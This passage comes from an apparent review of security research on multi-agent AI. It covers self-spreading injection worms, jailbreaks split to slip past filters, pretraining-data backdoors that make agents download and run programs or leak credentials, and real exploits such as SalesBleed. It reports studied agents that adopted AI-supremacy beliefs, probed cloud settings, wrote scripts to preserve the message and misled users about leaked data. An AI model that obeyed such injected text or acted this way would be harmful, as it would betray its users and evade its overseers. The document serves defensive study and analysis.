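Wu and colleagues explain this by arguing that a harmful payload limits the attacker's choice of pictures. The attacker's picture has to attract agents and make them misbehave, while a cure only has to attract them. Wu and colleagues conclude that every attack has a cure. But the defender has to find the cure after the attack arrives, and infection still peaked at 55% to 78%. By round 32, between 84% and 92% of agents had misbehaved at least once. That may be tolerable if the payload is an offensive sentence, but not if it deletes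 files. The study also tested only one kind of system, and found that the cure could make conversations monotonous because agents kept choosing the same pictures.

### Splitting a jailbreak to get past filters

Openly harmful text also puts attackers at a disadvantage because filters can look for it. *Agents Under Siege* (Khan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) studied networks in which each link carries a limited amount of text, messages arrive with unpredictable delays, and filters guard only some links. The attacker can write to one agent and wants to jailbreak another that outsiders can't reach.

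Their attack divides the jailbreak into pieces. It chooses routes with a standard method for moving goods through a network at the lowest cost, except that the goods are words and the cost is the risk that a filter catches them. The pieces may arrive in any order, so the attacker optimises them to work in every order. For *K* pieces, the attacker minimises

(1/*K*!) Σ −log *p*(harmful answer | pieces in that order),

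where the sum runs over all *K*! orders. Five pieces have 120 possible orders and eight have 40,320, so the researchers also developed a cheaper version that samples some of them.

On JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests, the attack succeeded 73% of the time against Llama-2-7B and 46% against Llama-3.1-8B. An established method that optimises a single string succeeded 2% and 0% of the time. Several versions of the guard models Llama Guard and PromptGuard failed to stop the new attack.

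The attacker needs to know the design of the target model, part of the network's layout and roughly where the filters are. The attack also relies on the agents in between forwarding messages unchanged, since agents that summarised them would probably spoil the pieces. Most importantly, the attack stops at its target, which would have to divide the text again and plan new routes to spread it further. Khan and colleagues therefore show how a harmful payload can get past filters to one valuable agent, but not how it could spread from agent to agent.

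### Harmless and harmful beliefs

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether agents could talk each other into harmful goals in ordinary language. In the first setting, six coding agents shared a project, a task list and a set of files. The researchers gave one agent a belief and a desire to spread it, and allowed it only to send messages. The harmless beliefs were that whales deserve protection and that AI systems do. The harmful ones were that a particular country should dominate the world and that AI should dominate people.

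The researchers evolved the messages by having a language model, Kimi K2.5, rewrite the instructions that infected the first agent. They tested each version on a team and used the most contagious versions to produce the next generation, usually for nine generations. At the end of each run, agents learned that they were about to lose their memories and could write down what mattered to them. An agent counted as infected only if these notes clearly advocated the belief.

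Harmless beliefs spread on models of all kinds. For example, one team running on Claude Haiku 4.5 took up a project to translate whale calls. Belief in AI supremacy spread on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not on Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Both kinds of belief spread poorly when the first agent could contact only one teammate, because the message rarely survived the second hop.

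Even the Gemini agents that adopted AI supremacy seldom tried anything dangerous. In one of 20 trials, an agent tried to reach the settings of the cloud server it ran on. More often, agents wrote scripts to preserve the message, or discussed converting or shutting out teammates that hadn't accepted it.

The second setting was a chain, meant to resemble a large network where agents meet briefly. Two agents talked for up to ten turns each, then lost the conversation and kept only their files. The software loaded one of these files, which described the agent's identity, into the agent's standing instructions whenever the agent became active. Newly infected agents then met uninfected ones, continuing the chain for up to ten hops. The researchers bred new messages for this setting because most of the old ones either failed to spread or lost much of their content.

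Messages often kept spreading after the original belief had faded from them. One message about AI supremacy became an offer to write monitoring scripts, and another about American dominance became advice about the Linux computers the agents ran on. Agents retold the message in their own words and mixed it with their default instructions to be helpful, which tended to make it more acceptable to the next agent. Retelling therefore favours defenders who want to limit damage, even when it doesn't stop the spread.

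Most of the messages that kept their meaning did so by including an instruction to copy them exactly. Some harmful beliefs survived all ten hops on Gemini 3 Flash this way, but none spread on Haiku 4.5.

Many of the successful messages also had an odd style, with talk of resonance, consciousness and networks of "nodes". Removing this style usually weakened harmful messages more than harmless ones, so it may have worked as a mild jailbreak by making the content seem less objectionable. But Kimi K2.5 also used the style in messages that hadn't been selected for their ability to spread, so the model that wrote the messages was probably the source of much of it.

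### Harmful actions that look like routine work

Papadopoulos and colleagues then replaced the beliefs with four actions: writing a cryptocurrency advertisement to a file, secretly altering a programming tool so that it marked every file, deleting files from a user's home folder, and running an installation script from an unknown source. They bred most of the messages carrying these actions against Haiku 4.5, the more resistant of their two main models. Messages for all four actions spread on both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

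The most telling message presented file deletion as tidying a shared machine that a previous user had left in a mess. Haiku 4.5 deleted the files and passed the message on, even though it had rejected every harmful belief. Refusal still had some effect. The researchers repeatedly failed to breed a message that would make Haiku 4.5 steal secrets, and some agents that had accepted the installation message inspected the script instead of running it.

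| Model | Belief in AI supremacy, coding team | Four actions, chain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spread | Spread |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Did not spread | Spread |
| GPT-5.4 | Did not spread | Spread about as well as on Haiku 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Did not spread | Did not spread |

The behavior of Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 is consistent with safety training mainly catching obvious harm. Sonnet 4.6, however, objected to the copying itself. Even when the researchers put the message in the first agent's own identity file, Sonnet deleted it and warned the other agent. They couldn't breed a message that spread on Sonnet, even when the action was harmless. Gemini 3.1 Pro also treated self-copying as a danger sign, though its resistance weakened when its identity file was blank.

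An agent with the message in its identity file infected the next agent 55% of the time, so an outbreak could grow if each infected agent met at least two new ones. If the agent stored the message only in other files, the rate fell to 17%, mostly because the agent never tried to spread it. Agents with coding tasks also spread the message less often, since they often kept working on the task and didn't return to the message.

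Over 20 hops, some messages became more likely to spread. One change that helped a message spread turned an order to run something immediately into advice for agents that didn't yet have the tool. Another added the names of earlier agents that had passed the message on. Selection can therefore make a harmful request look more routine without any help from the attacker.

Spreading through public posts was much harder. The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents, but couldn't evolve a post that infected two agents in succession. Agents were less likely to accept posts than direct messages, and the few that accepted one diluted it when they wrote their own. The researchers got further by having the installation script overwrite the agent's identity file, so the agent didn't have to copy anything. On Gemini 3 Flash, that version completed one hop about 60% of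 the time.

The researchers also searched Moltbook itself and found about 2,000 posts, by some 400 authors, that tried to spread this kind of message. None seems to have passed along a chain of agents. In the most prominent case, seven automated accounts wrote most of the posts, and the few other agents that joined in stopped soon after those accounts did.

### A warning against copying

The most effective defence in *Mind Viruses* was a short paragraph at the end of the agent's identity file. It warned about self-spreading ideas and told the agent to refuse any request that it was also asked to pass on. In the chain, this stopped the four action messages completely. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the message.

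The researchers then tried to evolve messages that could overcome the warning, a better test than most prompt-level defences get. After 15 generations and more than 150 messages, none spread beyond the first hop on Haiku 4.5. For the cryptocurrency advertisement, only one version infected even the first agent, about 5% of the time.

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that defenders currently have a heavy advantage against this kind of attack. They explain that agents soon stop passing a message on unless its copying instructions are explicit and prominent. An attacker can describe a deletion as tidying up, but a request to pass the message to the next agent is harder to disguise.

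They didn't test established jailbreaks against the warning, and they bred messages against it on only one model. The warning could also interfere with normal work, because a coordinator may have good reason to tell an agent to pass something on. Peigné and colleagues' safety instructions made agents reject many harmless requests, so developers would need to check whether the warning does the same.

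### Why AgentWorm appears to disagree

*AgentWorm* reports success rates from 57% to 69% depending on the payload, and with 750 trials for each payload, the gap is too large to be due to chance. This contradicts the paper's claim that the payload made no difference, a result that would be surprising if refusal matters. Averaging the three routes for each model shows where the gap comes from.

| Model | Collecting details | Wasting resources | Fetching orders |
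|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 84% | 75% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 85% | 69% |
| GLM-5 | 69% | 51% | 47% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 63% | 53% | 51% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 51% | 43% | 26% |

Fetching orders was the most successful payload on Minimax, the most compliant model, but on Kimi, the most resistant, it succeeded only half as often as collecting details. The payload seems to matter most for models already inclined to refuse.

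The researchers also worded all three payloads to look like routine work. They tested no harmless payload for comparison and none whose purpose was explicit. Their results are therefore closest to those for the four actions in *Mind Viruses* and support the same conclusion, that harmful actions can spread well in routine language. These results have little bearing on openly harmful beliefs.

The two papers also count infections differently. *AgentWorm* counted a trial as a failure if the agent refused to run the payload, even if it passed the worm on. When Minimax encountered the worm on a web page, overall success ranged from 42% to 90% depending on the payload, but the agent passed the worm on in 78% to 96% of trials. *Mind Viruses* judged infection by what the agent wrote in its files and recorded separately whether it performed the action. By that standard, the payload would probably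 have affected *AgentWorm*'s success rates less.

The results for warnings are harder to reconcile, since *AgentWorm* still succeeded 37% of the time against its strongest one, while the warning in *Mind Viruses* stopped the spread. Several differences could explain this:

- None of *AgentWorm*'s warnings told the agent to be suspicious of a request to pass something on.
- *AgentWorm* also spread through web pages and skills, while the chain in *Mind Viruses* used only messages between agents.
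- The two papers tested their warnings on different models. *AgentWorm*'s included Minimax, which rarely refused anything.
- *AgentWorm* allowed repeated attempts on each target, while two agents in *Mind Viruses* met only once.

The worm's route can't fully explain the gap, because *AgentWorm*'s strongest warning still left a 35% success rate when the worm travelled as direct text. The wording of the warnings is the most plausible main cause. *AgentWorm*'s warnings relied on the model judging where an instruction came from, which models do badly, while the *Mind Viruses* warning relied on it spotting a feature that nearly every worm has. Sonnet 4.6's behaviour supports this, since it checked for the same feature without a warning. But neither paper tested the other's warning, so the choice of models could account for much of the gap. Testing the *Mind Viruses* warning on *AgentWorm*'s models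 would be an easy way to find out.

### Which payloads favour the attacker

Openly harmful payloads shift the balance towards defenders, most of all on models that refuse reliably. When the reproduction number *R* is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one agent infects 1/(1 − *R*) agents on average, counting the first. If refusal cuts *R* from 1.6 to 0.8, an attack that might have taken over much of a network stops after an average of five agents. An attacker may still prefer an openly harmful payload if reaching a single agent is worthwhile, as in *Agents Under Siege*, or if the attacker can optimise against the model's internals, as in *Agent Smith*.

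Harmless payloads spread more easily, but they give the attacker little beyond nuisance or publicity. The attacker does best with a harmful payload that looks like routine work, because it spreads almost as easily as a harmless one and does real damage. *AgentWorm*'s third payload is only an instruction to fetch orders, so the attacker can choose the harm after the worm has spread. Each model can still refuse the orders when they arrive, which may limit the damage but comes too late to limit the spread.

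Defenders can partly offset this by training or warning agents to distrust requests to copy, since that defence applies whether or not the payload is harmful. Attackers will most likely respond by making the copying look routine too. OpenAI's self-copying email and the virus in shared files already do this, and an agent watching for requests to pass something on might not recognise either.

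## How training-data poisoning changes the balance

An attacker who poisons a model's training data can teach it a harmful behaviour before release, then set it off with a message that contains the right trigger. The attacker doesn't have to persuade an agent with a suspicious request that it might refuse. But the attacker has to plant the data long before the attack, without knowing what else the model will be trained on, and this gives defenders time to respond.

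### Planting and triggering a backdoor

A model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when developers train it to predict vast amounts of text, much of it from the web. Then, in post-training, they use smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to teach it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. Outsiders can reach the pretraining data most easily, so a typical attack targets that data.

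1. The attacker publishes documents that link a trigger to a behaviour.
2. A developer's crawler collects some of them, and some of those get past the developer's filters.
3. The model learns the link along with everything else.
4. The developer post-trains the model on clean data, which may or may not weaken the link.
5. After release, the trigger appears in something an agent reads, and the agent carries out the behaviour. Otherwise it acts normally.

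Attackers can get a similar effect by planting text in an agent's memory or retrieval database after release. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* distinguishes planted text from a backdoor trained into the model because the two need different remedies. Planted text affects only the agents that read it, whatever model they run on, and deleting it stops further retrieval. A backdoor affects every agent running on the model, whatever is in the agent's memory, and stays until somebody retrains or replaces the model. A company that switches models without clearing its agents' memories could therefore leave an attack in place.

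### Why 250 documents can be enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training data. Researchers used to measure poisoning by that share, which made large models look safer because even 0.1% of a huge dataset is an impractical number of documents to poison.

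The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. They wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise. They trained 72 models, including some on half or double the usual amount of data.

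The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this didn't weaken the attack, even though the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the larger model's training tokens. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

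However, making a model output gibberish is much less serious than hijacking an agent. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they never tested whether the pretraining backdoors survived realistic post-training. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They also left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents, and they trained no model larger than 13 billion parameters.

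### Backdoors that make agents run commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested both whether a backdoor survives later training and whether it affects an agent's actions. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then trained each on clean data to work as a command-line agent. The backdoor made the agent download a program from the attacker's website and run it.

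They tried two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation, which the attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which the victim's computer might supply. They also compared documents that showed an agent obeying the trigger with documents that stated the rule in prose, as a technical manual might. The prose documents worked much better, succeeding on 92.7% of prompts with the file path trigger and the largest model, compared with 3.2% for the demonstrations.

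| Model size (parameters) | File path, prose documents | Rare string, prose documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In these figures, a prompt counts as a success if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts. The average rate per attempt could be as low as 8% for the file path and 0.35% for the rare string on the largest model. The 32-attempt measure suits a file path that an agent processes every day, but it overstates what an attacker could expect from one message.

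The strong results also needed far more than 250 poisoned documents. In this experiment, 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, and with 50,000 it worked on 0.8%, so both figures are probably noisy (each comes from a single training run). Nobody has shown that a few hundred documents can make an agent run an attacker's program.

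Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, since success rose with model size. But in an experiment on a different behaviour, the effect persisted less in a larger model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models to favour one company over a rival. After clean instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Post-training may do more to change how a model talks about companies than how it responds to a trigger that never appears during that training. Both experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones.

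### Getting the documents into the data

Graf and colleagues also estimated how much planted text would reach a training set. They simulated adding comments to pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, 72% of the planted comments survived when software extracted the text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. At these rates, about 0.13% of attempts on random pages would succeed, so an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to plant 250 documents.

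An attacker who targeted only pages with comment sections would need to post about 6,300 comments, if every site accepted them, which a spammer could easily do. Planting 500,000 documents this way would take nearly 13 million comments, and somebody would be more likely to notice. Comments may also be less effective at poisoning a model, because those in the simulation averaged under 40 words, while the documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens.

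### Ten agents on one model

Suppose each model has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor that an attacker can trigger. One company runs ten agents on a single model, and another runs ten agents on ten independently trained models.

| | One shared model | Ten independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of backdoored agents | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one is backdoored | 5% | 40% |
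| Chance that at least six are | 5% | about 1 in 360,000 |
| Chance that all ten are | 5% | about 1 in 10 trillion |

Using different models helps if the attacker needs many agents to fail together, for example to win a vote or disable every backup. It does harm if the attacker needs only one. If a company's ten agents can all read the customer database, using ten models instead of one makes it eight times as likely that a backdoored agent has that access. Using different models therefore works best with narrow permissions, or where agents have to agree before any of them acts.

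Real models are also less independent than the table assumes. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for one major open training set and all of two others, so one successful campaign could poison several developers' models. If 2 of the 5 percentage points come from a shared source that poisons all ten models together, the chance that they all fail is 2%, however different the models are otherwise. Models that different companies have fine-tuned from the same base may also share any backdoor in it.

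If all the agents share a backdoor, the attacker doesn't need a worm, because one email to everybody or one widely read document could trigger them all without any agent passing it on. A guard agent on the same model would have the backdoor too. *Compositional Threat Analysis* adds that the person who sends the trigger need not be the person who planted the backdoor. Satoshi Matsuoka, who wrote it, found no public case up to August 5, 2026 in which a dormant backdoor had led to destruction on this scale.

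Some backdoor triggers don't require the attacker to send a message. The test backdoors in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) respond to the user's city, a range of network addresses, the language of a request or a formal style. A company's agents may all connect from the same range of addresses, so one such trigger could activate them all. When a trigger has to pass between agents, an ordinary file path is probably more likely to be passed on than a strange string, because the next agent may need the path to do its work.

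### What defenders gain when the attacker moves first

A poisoner has to write the documents before the developer has settled the training data, the filters or the post-training, whereas other attackers can adapt to a finished defence. Souly and colleagues make this point in explaining why they published. The defender can inspect both the data and the model after the poisoner has written the documents.

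Imperfect filtering can help. If an attacker gets 250 documents into the training data and the developer removes 60% of them, 100 remain, which was too few in the gibberish experiments. If the attacker plants 2,500, the developer has to remove 96% to get down to 100. But the attacker can't see how many survived, and planting a large surplus makes discovery more likely.

Developers gain some further protection if they have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. The prose documents that Hu and colleagues used state their rule as a fact, so they might survive rewriting better than random tokens would.

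Retraining a large poisoned model is expensive, but the companies that use it can often switch to another model faster than an attacker can poison the replacement.

The poisoner still has some freedom to adapt. In the command-line attack, only the trigger and the web address are fixed in advance, and the attacker can change the program at that address at any time. An attacker can also test the trigger privately on the released model before using it on anyone.

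### Finding and removing backdoors

Ordinary testing is a poor way to detect poisoning. The poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues built performed about as well as clean ones on harmless tasks and almost never produced the command without the trigger. Backdoors are also unlikely to cause a general drop in quality that would warn defenders. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured such drops, but they deliberately used larger shares of poisoned data than researchers who plant backdoors do.

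*What the Model Cannot See* (2026) points out that an auditor who knows the trigger can find a backdoor by asking the model directly. Without the trigger, the auditor has to look for traces inside the model. In the paper's experiments, training a backdoor to evade one kind of detector made it easier for another to detect. This is encouraging for defenders who use several detectors, although the paper doesn't claim that the trade-off always holds.

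Other results vary widely:

- *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested two older detectors on attacks that it had strengthened. They classified models correctly 42% to 67% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%.
- *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports almost perfect separation of triggered inputs from harmless ones, even on a model trained to hide from detectors that read its internal state.
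- *BackFlush* (2026) cut the attack success rate from between 95% and 99% to under 1% without making the model noticeably worse. The triggers were typos, repeated words, phrases and patterns.

The almost perfect detector was tested against the closest thing to an adaptive attack, a model that was hiding from a different type of detector. It is still unclear how well the method would work against a backdoor trained specifically to evade it. Few attackers could train such a backdoor by poisoning web documents alone, since they control neither the training nor the finished weights. Somebody who releases a poisoned model for others to build on has much more control. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) studies whether such an attacker can prepare the backdoor to survive a later developer's training.

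Monitoring an agent's actions is more dependable than searching for a backdoor's trigger. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes SilentCall, a backdoor that activates in a chosen year and then, each time the agent uses a tool, adds a call that sends out login credentials. It worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and did not show up on standard alignment tests, but software that monitored tool calls could catch it. A rule that lets agents download programs only from approved addresses would likewise stop the command-line attack, whether the command came from an injection or from the model's training.

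### Backdoors and poisoned memory in multi-agent systems

There is little direct evidence about poisoned models working together. According to *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agent backdoors operated within a single agent until Zhu, Li and colleagues distributed a working payload across several in *Collaborative Shadows* (2025). They planted it in the agents' tools, not in the model.

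Each poisoned tool returned its normal result with an encrypted fragment attached. The fragments did nothing on their own, and no agent held all of them. After the agents finished the job, the attacker collected the fragments from their memories and assembled a program that stole data. The attack succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials on five models and barely affected the agents' normal work.

Ordinary code carried out most of the attack, so running the agents on different models would have given little protection. The attacker also had to poison several tools, write the user's request and read the agents' memories afterwards. Someone with that much access could probably steal the data more simply, but the experiment shows that inspecting agents one at a time can miss an attack.

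Researchers have tested poisoned memory more extensively. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) found that a trigger planted at one stage of an agent's work, such as its memory, could persist through later steps. Zhou and colleagues tested INFA-GUARD, the graph-based detector, partly by planting false information in the memories of agents running on Qwen3-235B. After three rounds of discussion, 44.0% of agents behaved wrongly without a defence, compared with 8.7% with INFA-GUARD. Challenger, a rival defence, raised the share to 54.3%.

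The memory attack's success rate was 11% higher when defenders dealt only with the agents the attacker controlled, and not with the others those agents had misled. Deleting a false memory may therefore come too late if other agents have already repeated it. Shared memory also stores text exactly, as Papadopoulos and colleagues note, so a planted instruction doesn't lose detail the way a retold message does.

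### Traits passed on through innocuous data

Filtering assumes that harmful training data looks different from harmless data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, found an exception, which they call subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write number sequences. They then trained a second copy of the same model, the "student", on those numbers. The student named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

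More worryingly, a teacher that had become broadly misaligned passed some of its misalignment to its student. About 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the training data. To explain the effect, they proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small step of training on any of the teacher's output generally moves the student towards the teacher.

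A backdoor can pass this way too, at least in part. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. In another test, a student picked up a teacher's tendency to cheat at chess, and tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training.

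These two students learned from the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens, which carry more information than the text alone and don't appear on web pages. The researchers also transferred a backdoor through text alone, but this took 4.5 million sequences.

Researchers disagree about how far the effect extends to ordinary training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, and could also disappear when the system prompt changed between training and testing. All the students in *Beyond Owls* used LoRA, so its results don't show whether the effect occurs without it.

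Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, so a backdoored agent's output could in principle pass the backdoor to later models. Nobody has shown this happening among deployed agents. Agents also don't seem to pick up such traits just by reading another model's output. Cloud and colleagues took numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for owls and put them in another model's prompt instead of training on them, and that model's preferences didn't change.

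*Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and did get a bias to spread through conversation. The researchers searched all 1,000 three-digit numbers for those that most increased a model's preference for a chosen animal, then told the first of six agents to promote one of those numbers. The agents discussed the number in turn, and the researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal. For lions, the chosen numbers raised the first agent's preference about 20 times as much as random numbers did, but the sixth agent's only about twice as much.

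In a chain of three agents, numbers chosen to make the model less truthful lowered its average score on a test of common misconceptions by only 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points, compared with numbers chosen to make it more truthful. Talking about numbers at all lowered the score more, from 78.7% to between 71% and 74%. The link between a number and an animal is also specific to each model, so agents running on a different model could repeat the number without picking up the bias.

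## Attacks and defences in deployed systems

Security researchers have repeatedly hijacked agents in commercial products, and criminals are building tools to do the same. But outside tests, nobody seems to have confirmed a case of an injection spreading from agent to agent by itself.

### Demonstrations, crimes and worms

Most of the well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 are demonstrations, in which researchers attacked a live product to prove it had a flaw. These are better evidence than simulations because companies were already using the software. But they don't show how often criminals try such attacks or succeed. They may also make defenders look more successful than they are, because researchers usually wait for a fix before they publish.

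Counts of real attacks can easily include demonstrations. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, covers injections that entered Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce through public forms. The entry classes them as harm that had already happened, but it credits the discovery to the security company Capsule Security, and both vendors released patches.

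*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target agents. They presumably expect to make money from the attacks, but that does not show how well the tools work.

A worm spreads when its victims' own agents pass it on, but a criminal campaign can be large without spreading this way. If 10,000 people install the same malicious extension from a marketplace, each of them gets it from the attacker, and the marketplace can stop the campaign by removing one file.

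No case of that kind is publicly confirmed. When OpenAI published its self-copying injections in September 2026, it said it had no sign of them in real incidents or anywhere else outside its training environments, according to CBINEWS. The self-spreading posts that Papadopoulos and colleagues found on Moltbook do not seem to have passed along a chain of agents either. Mousicos (2026) reported in *AI Worms* that Anthropic identified AI worms as a new threat in October, but this does not confirm an outbreak, and people also use "AI worm" for conventional malware that a model helps to steer.

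### SalesBleed and the fix it got around

Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep records of their customers and sales, and Agentforce is its platform for agents that work with those records. Many companies put a Salesforce form called Web-to-Lead on their public websites. Anyone can fill it in, and the answers become a record of a possible customer, or "lead".

In July 2025, the research group Noma Labs told Salesforce about an attack it called ForcedLeak. An attacker could put instructions in a lead form, and an agent that later handled the lead could follow them and send data out by adding a link to an outside image. Salesforce had a list of approved web addresses, but one domain on it had expired. Salesforce secured that domain and restricted its agents to addresses on the list, a control called Trusted URLs. Nudge Security dates the fix to September 8, 42 days after the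 report. The Hacker News (2025) passed on advice that customers search existing leads for suspicious instructions and clean data from untrusted sources.

Less than nine months later, the security company Zenity reported a way round Trusted URLs, an attack called SalesBleed, which it published in September 2026. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) and *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) describe how it worked.

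1. The attacker submitted a Web-to-Lead form that contained hidden instructions. This required no account or password.
2. The instructions sat in an ordinary record until an employee asked the agent to process the lead.
3. The agent followed them and looked up other records, including company names and the sizes of deals.
4. It put the stolen data into the address of an image. Trusted URLs should have blocked the address, but it misread some domain endings and special characters.
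5. The employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the data to the attacker's server. Nobody had to click on anything.

A variant used Slack, which automatically fetches a preview of any link in a message. In the browser version, even after the data had left, the agent could tell the employee that security policy had blocked the content. The hostile record also stayed in the database, so the attacker got another attempt each time an employee asked about the lead.

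Zenity also used the hostile lead to make the agent post phishing messages in Slack. The agent didn't have to ask for confirmation, and the messages didn't show who had prompted them, so colleagues saw requests from a trusted company tool. The demonstration targeted people, but if another agent had been reading the channel, the messages could have been the first step in the spread of a worm.

Salesforce released several fixes for SalesBleed, so published fix dates differ. It fixed the address filter on August 18, 78 days after Zenity's report. The last fix makes the agent ask for confirmation before posting. According to 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, Zenity confirmed that fix on September 21, 112 days after its report. 三村 found no public evidence that anyone had used SalesBleed in a real attack.

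The fixes in both years mainly closed ways for data to get out. Trusted URLs was never meant to stop the agent from obeying a stranger's text, as 三村 points out, so a new way to get data out would make the old attack useful again. Narrower permissions would have been a more lasting control. In Zenity's test, the agent that read leads could also read customer accounts. An agent with access only to the lead it was handling would have given an attacker little to steal, whatever route the attacker found. But employees couldn't have asked that agent to compare a new lead with existing customers, which is probably one reason they wanted an agent.

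### Forged clicks and trusted colleagues

Attackers can sometimes exploit the software around a model instead of fooling the model itself. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that any other extension in a user's browser could take over Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. The agent started any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicked, but its software didn't check that the click was real. Six lines of code could forge a click and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold rated the flaw critical for users who had switched on "Act without asking", because the agent then read this data silently.

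This isn't prompt injection in the strict sense, since the attacker supplies no instructions of their own. Training the model to distrust outside text would do little good, because the model receives a request the product was designed to carry out. Checking that a person really clicked would stop the attack. The attacker also has to get a hostile extension into the victim's browser, which is harder than filling in a form.

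The work closest to a multi-agent attack appeared in October 2026 and concerned the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and protocols such as A2A (Agent2Agent), which carry messages between agents. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, describes chains of attack that the security specialist Sayed Anas Mohiuddin calls "protocol pivoting", in which every component does its normal job. An injection enters one agent, which passes it to a second as an ordinary work request. The second agent trusts the first and forwards the request to an MCP server, which may hold passwords and have access to internal systems.

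Mohiuddin's examples included a flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox that let an attacker redirect the server to internal addresses or any outside address. Google rated it 8 out of 10 for severity and fixed it in version 1.5.0. A flaw in a Rapid7 tool scored only 2.7. These are conventional software bugs that programmers know how to fix. Agents make them more dangerous because a stranger's email may now reach a server that only internal software could reach before.

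| Attack | Way in | Access gained | Harm it could do | Fix | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Public form | The agent's access to sales records | Theft of customer data | 42 days | Up-to-date list of approved addresses, strictly enforced |
| SalesBleed, data theft | Public form | The agent's access to leads and accounts | Theft of customer data | 78 days | Access only to the lead being processed |
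| SalesBleed, Slack | Public form | The agent's right to post | Phishing of colleagues | 112 days | Confirmation before posting |
| MCP Toolbox | Request passed on by a trusted agent | The server's network access | Requests to internal systems | Version 1.5.0 | Fixed list of addresses the server may contact |

### What the lack of a confirmed worm tells us

The lack of a confirmed case is good evidence that no large worm has spread. Suppose each owner of an infected agent has a 1% chance of noticing. With 20 infected agents, there is an 82% chance that nobody notices. With 1,000, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. A small outbreak could therefore have gone unreported, especially since *AgentWorm* found that infected agents can pass a worm on without doing visible harm.

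The absence of known successful worms is weak evidence that worms can't spread, because nobody knows how many attackers have tried. If 100 serious attempts had all failed, we could be fairly confident that the success rate was below about 3%. If there had been only two attempts and both had failed, the success rate could be as high as 78% at the same level of confidence.

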